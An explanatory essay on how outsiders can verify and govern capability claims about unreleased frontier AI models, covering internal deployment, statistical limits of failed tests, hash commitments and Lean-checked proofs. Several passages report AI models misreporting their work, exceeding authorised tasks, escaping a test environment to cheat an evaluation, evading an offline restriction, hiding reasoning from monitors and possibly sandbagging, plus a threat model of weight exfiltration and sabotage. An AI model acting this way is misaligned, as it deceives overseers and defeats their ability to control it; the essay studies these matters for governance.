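# Verifying and governing frontier AI capabilities that are never deployed or tested

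## What it means for a capability to be undeployed or untested

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models and test their own before offering them to customers. Once a model is released, anyone with access can try it and compare results with others. Until then, or if the model is never released, the public learns mostly what the company chooses to publish. Legislators, regulators and rival companies still have to make decisions about these models, and many of those decisions depend on a capability claim, which is a statement that a given model can or cannot do a stated task under stated conditions.

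Undeployed and untested capabilities are different, though people easily confuse them. A company may test a model for months without ever giving outsiders access to it, and a model with millions of users may never have attempted the one task that worries a regulator.

### Four situations

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model ever reaches customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the system is not yet doing any work. They note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal system read its private code or launch training runs. The internal model can therefore do things that the product built from it cannot. In a recent example, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI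 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years.

A developer may also finish a model and then decide not to release it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds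 that the model had improved on "laziness", or reduced effort on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers cannot repeat these tests because they never received the model. They received a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

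Some capabilities are hard to test because a literal test could be illegal or harmful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which the company must take stated precautions. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches Critical, the higher of the two cybersecurity thresholds, if, with tools and without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and run a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Testing the first condition literally would mean running the model against real critical systems. Doing so without the owners' consent is a crime in most countries, and a success could cause the damage that the threshold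 exists to prevent. OpenAI has nonetheless placed several models at this level, beginning with GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, presumably on evidence short of a literal test.

Finally, people make claims about models that nobody has trained. Kwon and Casper cite the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". In a nearer case, OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that in the summer of 2026 it held back some large reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for future versions of Astra, and that it restarted one of them on 28 August. If a regulator had asked during the pause what these future versions could do, OpenAI could honestly have offered only a forecast, because the versions did not yet exist.

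Evidence is missing for a different reason in each of these situations. Good evidence about an internal or cancelled model may well exist but be hard to obtain. One answer is embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. Direct evidence about attacks on real infrastructure may not exist anywhere, even in the developer's files. For an untrained model, evaluators can examine only its predecessors and the plans for it. A single model can also be in more than one of these situations. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally by the time of its release. OpenAI also placed the model at the Critical cyber level. The release let outsiders try the model, but it did not make a literal test of that threshold any safer.

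### How a model can do harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, which evaluates frontier models, argues that powerful AI can be dangerous before it reaches customers. Safety rules for ordinary products assume that the danger starts with the customer. Manufacturers crash-test cars and run clinical trials on medical devices before sale because the buyer bears most of the risk.

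Theft is one reason. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers needed to run the model, and a thief who copies the file can use it however they like. METR observes that this risk is harder to reverse than the others. A company can take a product offline or tell its staff to stop using it, but without strong security the weights remain a liability for as long as the company holds them, even if it cancels the release.

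METR's next concern is that employees could misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. A test run after internal use has begun comes too late to prevent any misuse that has already happened. METR also warns that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, with tools) may pursue goals that nobody intended. It says an agent could sabotage further research, copy the model's weights out of the company's computers, or try to win human supporters by persuasion or coercion, even during training.

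The essay cites no incidents, and its argument could fairly have been called hypothetical in January 2025, but incidents of unintended action by unreleased models have since been reported. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Mills also attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the platform to cheat on an evaluation. Neither incident involved theft of weights or misuse by an employee, and METR's case for those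 dangers still rests on reasoning about motive and opportunity.

METR acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some security through obscurity. It wants developers to keep testing before release but to do more of the work earlier, by forecasting capabilities before training and testing for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It also wants them to secure the weights better and disclose their policies, even for models that stay private. OpenAI's framework goes some way towards this because, as Help Net Security notes, it requires safeguards during development whatever the release plans.

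### Why outsiders depend on the developer's word

When a model is released, users complain, researchers publish analyses, and journalists and competitors look for faults, so information about it gets out whether or not the developer likes it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so information gets out only when the company discloses it. They compare this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. AI regulators need information to know what to ask about, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Existing laws cover internal use too unevenly to solve this problem.

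Outsiders get testimony instead. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or replaced it with a cover story to satisfy human monitors. Mills also reported that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees reportedly feared that executives would put profits first.

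OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited delays it had accepted in the early training of a recent model for the sake of security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and neither reply, as Mills prints it, disputes that stronger models exist. But the central claim, "far more powerful", is hard for a regulator to assess because it comes without a model version, a task or a score, and nobody outside can question the people who made it. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. Sworn testimony would be better than anonymous testimony, but the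 employees would still be describing a model that their listeners cannot try.

If the companies decided to keep their best models internal, the situation would become more common. They would then offer outsiders the results of the models' work in mathematics, science or business, but not the models themselves.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

OpenAI decided in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, a sibling model released with it, did not. The tests, as thezvi lists them, include finding the cause of failed research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. Showing that a model meets the threshold requires quite different evidence from showing that it does not.

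The verdict on Astra is a claim of presence, meaning that a model can do something. One success can establish such a claim without further searching, if the documentation shows that the success was real and how much of it a human contributed. Checking the evidence does not always require access to the model. For example, mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it.

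The verdict on Sol is a claim that a model cannot do something. Failed attempts support such a claim but never prove it, because a model can fail for reasons other than inability. The testers may have written poor prompts, withheld a tool or stopped the model too early. They try to avoid such mistakes through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training and computing budget to get a model to show what it can do. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own results suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and held back. That is a guess, but given the conflicting results, OpenAI's flat scores should not be treated as proof that the capability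 had not grown.

Even without sandbagging or poor prompts, chance sets a limit on what failures can show. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success at all solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

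This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is close to 3/*n* for more than a few dozen trials.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. A hundred failures are more reassuring, but a model whose true success rate is at the 3% bound has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next hundred attempts. That is little reassurance when the harm needs to happen only once and the model can run in many copies.

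The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A hundred runs with the same badly written prompt share the same defect, and in the worst case amount to one trial. The bound also holds only for the conditions tested, which can greatly affect the results. Help Net Security gives error rates for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, on a set of prompts meant to induce errors. Terra made errors on 16.7% of the prompts at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model works on a problem before it answers, and on 4.3% at maximum effort. More trials at low effort, however many, would not have revealed the error rate at maximum effort.

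### Turning a vague claim into a checkable one

Nobody can test a developer's claim that its unreleased model "is not dangerous", partly because the claim mixes up what the model can do with what it tends to do. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, specifically what it did without permission and how it reported on its work. A model with harmless abilities could still behave badly, and dangerous abilities could accompany good conduct. A capability claim has to leave conduct aside and name five things.

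The first is the model version. "GPT-6.1" will not do, since OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal models are worse in this respect: as Kwon and Casper note, a company can go on adjusting them continuously, with no release date to fix a version, so a claim that was true in March may be about a different system by June. The claim should also name the task, in terms that let a stranger score the result, and then the tools, the budget for each attempt, and the success rate with the number of trials behind it. An invented example for cybersecurity might run:

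> In each of 300 attempts, the 3 November snapshot of model M, in its helpful-only version, had a test machine, a debugger and the source code of a different hardened program. It had no internet access and could use at most 20 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Two engineers had spent four weeks improving its prompts and tools. The model produced no working exploit, so at 95% confidence, its success rate on programs of this kind, under these conditions, is below 1%.

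This is a much narrower claim than "not dangerous", so a critic can challenge it more specifically. They could ask whether internet access or ten times the budget would have changed the result, and whether these 300 programs resemble the ones a real attacker would choose. An examiner with access to the snapshot could rerun the test. A single exploit found later would not refute the stated rate, which allows for rare successes, but it would establish the corresponding claim that the capability is present.

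Developers already come close to this standard when they publish claims about commercial performance. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, at maximum effort, solves 50.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with a published 21.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. This claim includes the version, effort setting, tasks and success rate, and lacks only the tools and the number of attempts per task.

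Before training begins, a developer has no model snapshot to name, but it can still write down the task, the tools, the budget and the rate it expects. Once the model exists, an examiner can compare the forecast with the result.

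## What a developer's announcement and published results can show

In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, including draft blog posts about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts credited the model with "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, until then the company's best, and described it as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model and called it "a step change". The reported passages contain no task, score or number of trials, so nobody outside the company could check the claims. Investors acted on them anyway, and on 27 March a fund of cybersecurity shares fell 4.5% and shares in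 Tenable, a security company, fell 9%, The Indian Express reported.

Anthropic described the leaked documents as early drafts of content it was considering for publication. Whoever wrote them presumably did so for the same readers as any other announcement, so the fact that they leaked is little reason to trust them more than a press release.

### Why a developer might misstate what its model can do

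Companies gain from sounding strong when they are about to sell shares. The Decoder expected Anthropic and OpenAI to time the release of their strongest models to suit the stock market listings that both planned for 2026. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) similarly says that OpenAI's mathematics results could help the company before its listing by suggesting that its models are close to matching people at all mental work. Customers and lawmakers are also audiences. A company that calls its own model dangerous gives lawmakers a reason to regulate the whole field, possibly on terms that the company can afford and smaller rivals can't.

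A claim can be true even when the developer has a motive to make it. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the week the company's shares began trading, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was wrong, and the proof turned out to be correct.

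Developers also have reasons to understate their models' capabilities. If OpenAI judges that a model falls below one of its capability thresholds, it avoids having to add extra safeguards, and a law with similar thresholds would strengthen that incentive. A company may also want to hide a lead from competitors, since news of it could prompt them to try for the same result. OpenAI said it pursued the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

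Understating a capability is probably easier to get away with than overstating it. If a company boasts of a result, outsiders can ask to see it, but they have nothing to ask for if the company claims to have none. An honest statement of weakness can also go out of date quickly. ETV Bharat reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and did not expect the methods to lead to a proof. Alpöge announced his proof three months later.

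### How far a bare statement should move a reader

A reader can weigh a statement by asking how much more likely the developer would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. In symbols,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

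Suppose a developer says that its unreleased model can break into a hardened operating system without human help. Before the announcement, a regulator thought this 30% likely. She judges that the company would make the statement 90% of the time if it were true and, with a share sale coming up, 45% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.86 and the probability to 46%, so she should still think the claim slightly more likely false than true. The company then publishes a working exploit, and an independent laboratory confirms it. If she thinks that result is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to about 17 and the probability to about 94%.

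The 45% is the figure most worth disputing. Legal penalties for false statements would lower it, and at 9% the same bare announcement would have raised the regulator's estimate from 30% to 81%. The same calculation applies to denials. Suppose she again starts at 30%, and the company would deny having the capability 95% of the time if the model lacked it and 70% of the time if the model had it. A denial would then lower her estimate only to 24%.

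Readers using this formula may easily count the same evidence more than once, for instance by treating ten news stories that repeat one press release as ten pieces of evidence. They may also apply the ratio to the wrong claim. A confirmed exploit is strong evidence that someone at the company can write such exploits with the model's help. But the regulator's claim included the words "without human help", and if an expert could have done the hard part, the exploit is nearly as likely when that claim is false as when it is true. Her factor of twenty therefore assumes good evidence about who did the work.

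### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs are close to the best case because outsiders can check them without the model. Alpöge published his on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he released no human-readable version because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

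Checking the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog, describes how the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. This ruled out the possibility that the theorem was an easier statement labelled as the Riemann Hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof. Several checking programs then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The programs ran on an inert export, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

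Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using Lean to check another program's proofs isn't circular. The part of Lean that checks proofs is small and follows fixed logical rules, unlike a statistical language model. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and these are unlikely to share a bug.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found no assumptions in the main theorems beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The checked result also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for what are called Dirichlet L-functions, though not every broader version. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. That reflects the institute's rules more than any doubt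 about the proof, because they require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

The announcement shows much less about Claude. It did not name the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, and the description of it as an unreleased research model comes from Mills's report in Axios. By his own account, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations. He wrote that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced me" near the end. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks.

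This supports the claim that an expert mathematician and some version of Claude, with an unstated amount of computing power, could prove the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks. But a regulator who wants to know what the model could do alone, or with a less able partner, has to rely on Alpöge's description of who did what.

OpenAI's mathematical results are harder to judge as a whole. In September 2026 the company said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not name them, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known question in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.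 The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

Many of the results come with Lean proofs, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that affected the other two, and the company revised 14 more. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it covers only the errors that OpenAI found almost at once. Other errors may take much longer to find, because the papers without Lean proofs need human readers and some are barely readable. Information Age quotes a senior mathematician who said that if he had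 received one as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

It seems reasonable to divide the results in the release into two groups: those established by a Lean proof whose statement matches the original problem, and those that remain claims by a competent company with an interest in their being true.

Lean can confirm a proof, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in August about ten earlier results from OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased. A mathematician also has to judge whether the answer matters. Lean also cannot establish whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these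 problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The solutions may well have been correct, but they were evidence of GPT-5's skill at searching the literature.

### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

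Software flaws offer similar evidence. Anyone with the program can run the input that is supposed to crash it and see whether it does, without access to the model that found the flaw.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected technology and security companies because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the company's technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also compared models on a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181. They add in a footnote that the test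 program lacked the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits would not have broken into Firefox as people ordinarily run it.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The flaws that Anthropic could describe included a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old one that gives a stranger full control of certain FreeBSD servers. Programmers can confirm from the code that these flaws are real and how long they had been there, but only Anthropic can vouch that Mythos found them with no human help after the first prompt.

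Critics objected that the evidence was thin. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that only seven of the 244 pages in the model's system card (the developer's safety report) deal with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. It adds that these pages have no comparison baseline and never mention fuzzers, the standard tools that find flaws by feeding a program random input. The article by Carlini and colleagues partly answers this criticism by comparing Mythos with earlier Claude models on the same tasks, but it does not show how much a security team with ordinary tools and the same budget would have found.

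The companies with access could have helped settle such questions, but Anthropic at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic relaxed the rule after criticism. The UK's AI Security Institute also ran its own cyber tests on the model.

The public record has since grown. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for Mythos Preview and its other Claude models together:

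| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. But Anthropic engaged these firms, and it sends them the findings that appear serious first, so the rate may not hold for the remaining candidates. The 629 patches are better evidence, because the maintainers who wrote them are independent of Anthropic and have little reason to fix a flaw that isn't there. Anthropic also calls patches the more reliable measure, although a slow one. The patches are more than enough to show that Claude models find real flaws in widely used software. Counts like these can't establish the leaked claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model, because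 they don't compare it with those models.

### Proving possession without disclosure

For flaws that it could not yet describe, Anthropic published hash commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer writes a file that describes the flaw or contains the exploit.
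2. It puts the file through the hash function and publishes the string. In April Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3, in a version whose output is 56 characters long.
3. The file stays secret while the maintainers repair the software. Working back from the string to the file is computationally infeasible.
4. The developer publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the strings. If they match, the developer had this exact file when it published the string, because finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible too.

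Carlini and colleagues published such strings for browser and Linux kernel exploits, a smartphone lock-screen bypass and several other findings. They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. By November the dashboard listed 7,349 commitments.

Until the fourth step, a commitment proves very little because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the files "could be empty". Once the developer opens it, the commitment proves when the developer held the file, but not whether a model or an employee found the flaw. But the commitment dates on the dashboard come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the earliest copy of the page that someone else saved.

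A dishonest developer could also commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only the ones that came true. Anthropic's ledger guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries on the page, marked as such, so readers can count them.

The same method would work for a test score or a forecast about a hidden model, provided the developer adds a long random string to the file before hashing it. Without that string, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", an outsider could hash both words and see which result matched the published hash.

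### What selected successes leave out

Published results are usually successes, and the cost of a single success can be very misleading. The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and warn that the lower one makes sense only in hindsight. They also report failures. For example, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had failed to exploit any of them remotely.

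OpenAI disclosed less about its 722 manuscripts. It said it had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems would not give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. International Business Times reports that the company withheld the model's name and the prompts. Some of the most striking results also did not come from the fixed procedure that produced the rest. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* cites a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up people had edited for readability.

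Working time can mislead as much as price. OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution, but ETV Bharat reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. Human help is also in dispute here. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem, and they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, the solution could be correct and still be poor evidence of what the model can do without other people's ideas.

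Choosing which problems to try is a subtler form of help. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, thezvi passed on a report in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two released models, Sol and Fable, had since solved one of the same problems in their ordinary chat interfaces. His explanation is that the obstacle is often just asking the right question. If so, part of Astra's apparent advantage came from OpenAI's decision to try those problems.

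Outsiders can remove that advantage by choosing the questions themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

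Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The successful runs cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so a company that published only those runs would suggest that solving a hard open problem costs a few hundred dollars. Counting the failures, the cost was about $44,000 per problem solved. The repeated attempts also showed how much success depends on luck. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others only once in three attempts each.

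The 2 out of 68 is a success rate for finding a proof and formalising it in Lean within $300. The rate for finding a proof may be higher, because a model can find one and still reach that limit while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model behind the 722 manuscripts, but Bloom's list is also a partial check on it. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of those solutions to OpenAI's October release. OpenAI did not choose the list, so these solutions are better evidence of general ability than a selection of its own would be. But it has not said how many attempts it made on the 68 or what they cost. Before testing its next unreleased model, OpenAI could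 publish a hash of the problems it planned to try and the budget for each. Afterwards it could reveal the problems and budgets, along with a record of every attempt. Readers would still have to trust the record, but OpenAI could no longer drop failures from the list unnoticed.

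## Estimating capability from training figures and earlier models

A developer can choose which proofs and exploits to publish, but training produces numbers that don't depend on that choice. Two of these numbers, the amount of computing power used and the model's error in predicting text, can support an estimate of what an unseen model can do, as can the test scores of the developer's earlier models. These estimates all assume that the new model follows the pattern of the old ones, so they are least reliable when the developer changes its methods.

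Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a useful product, often with reinforcement learning.

### Training compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An outsider who learns how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate it as

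operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, so 95 days at one-third utilisation comes to roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. At one-half utilisation the answer is about 3 × 10^25.

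Forecasters estimate capability from compute using scaling laws, the regular patterns by which larger training runs have produced lower prediction error. Models with lower error have usually also done better on tests. The GPT models before GPT-5 followed this pattern, and each was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor.

Chip counts can also rule out a training run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve customers. If a company with 50,000 similar chips claimed to have finished such a run in three months, a regulator could reject the claim without seeing the model.

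Compute is a much worse guide to what the model can do. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI's researchers believe that its pretraining used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that training a model to reason was a cheaper way to improve it. By contrast, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, according to Transformer, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Outside estimates of the compute used in xAI's largest training run ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27 operations.

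A more recent disclosure makes the problem worse. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people overestimate the compute behind his company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he put most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, below 10^26 operations each, and many of them far below. That is less than five times the estimate above for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and below the level at which some laws start to apply. The figure covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments through which a company learns to train more efficiently. Those experiments may explain much of the gain.

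### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures the result of pretraining instead of its cost. The developer takes text that the model has not seen, and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability of the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity is e^*L*. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

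*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss and perplexity using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.25 after "I", then "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69. Their average, 0.77, is the loss, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

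Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published this measure for the company's models on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to use it when setting common limits on development. The test text comes from OpenAI's codebase. The table converts his figures on the assumption that he used natural logarithms, as Raschka does.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
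|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (forecast) | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

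The typical probability here is a geometric mean, e^−*L*. It rises by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open problems, so a small rise can accompany a very large change in ability.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 because earlier falls in loss brought new ones, and he warns that developers may not yet be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable there, and evaluation awareness to increase. This is a useful warning, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a model at 0.69 could design a pathogen. Pachocki lists the measure's lack of a direct link to any task as a weakness.

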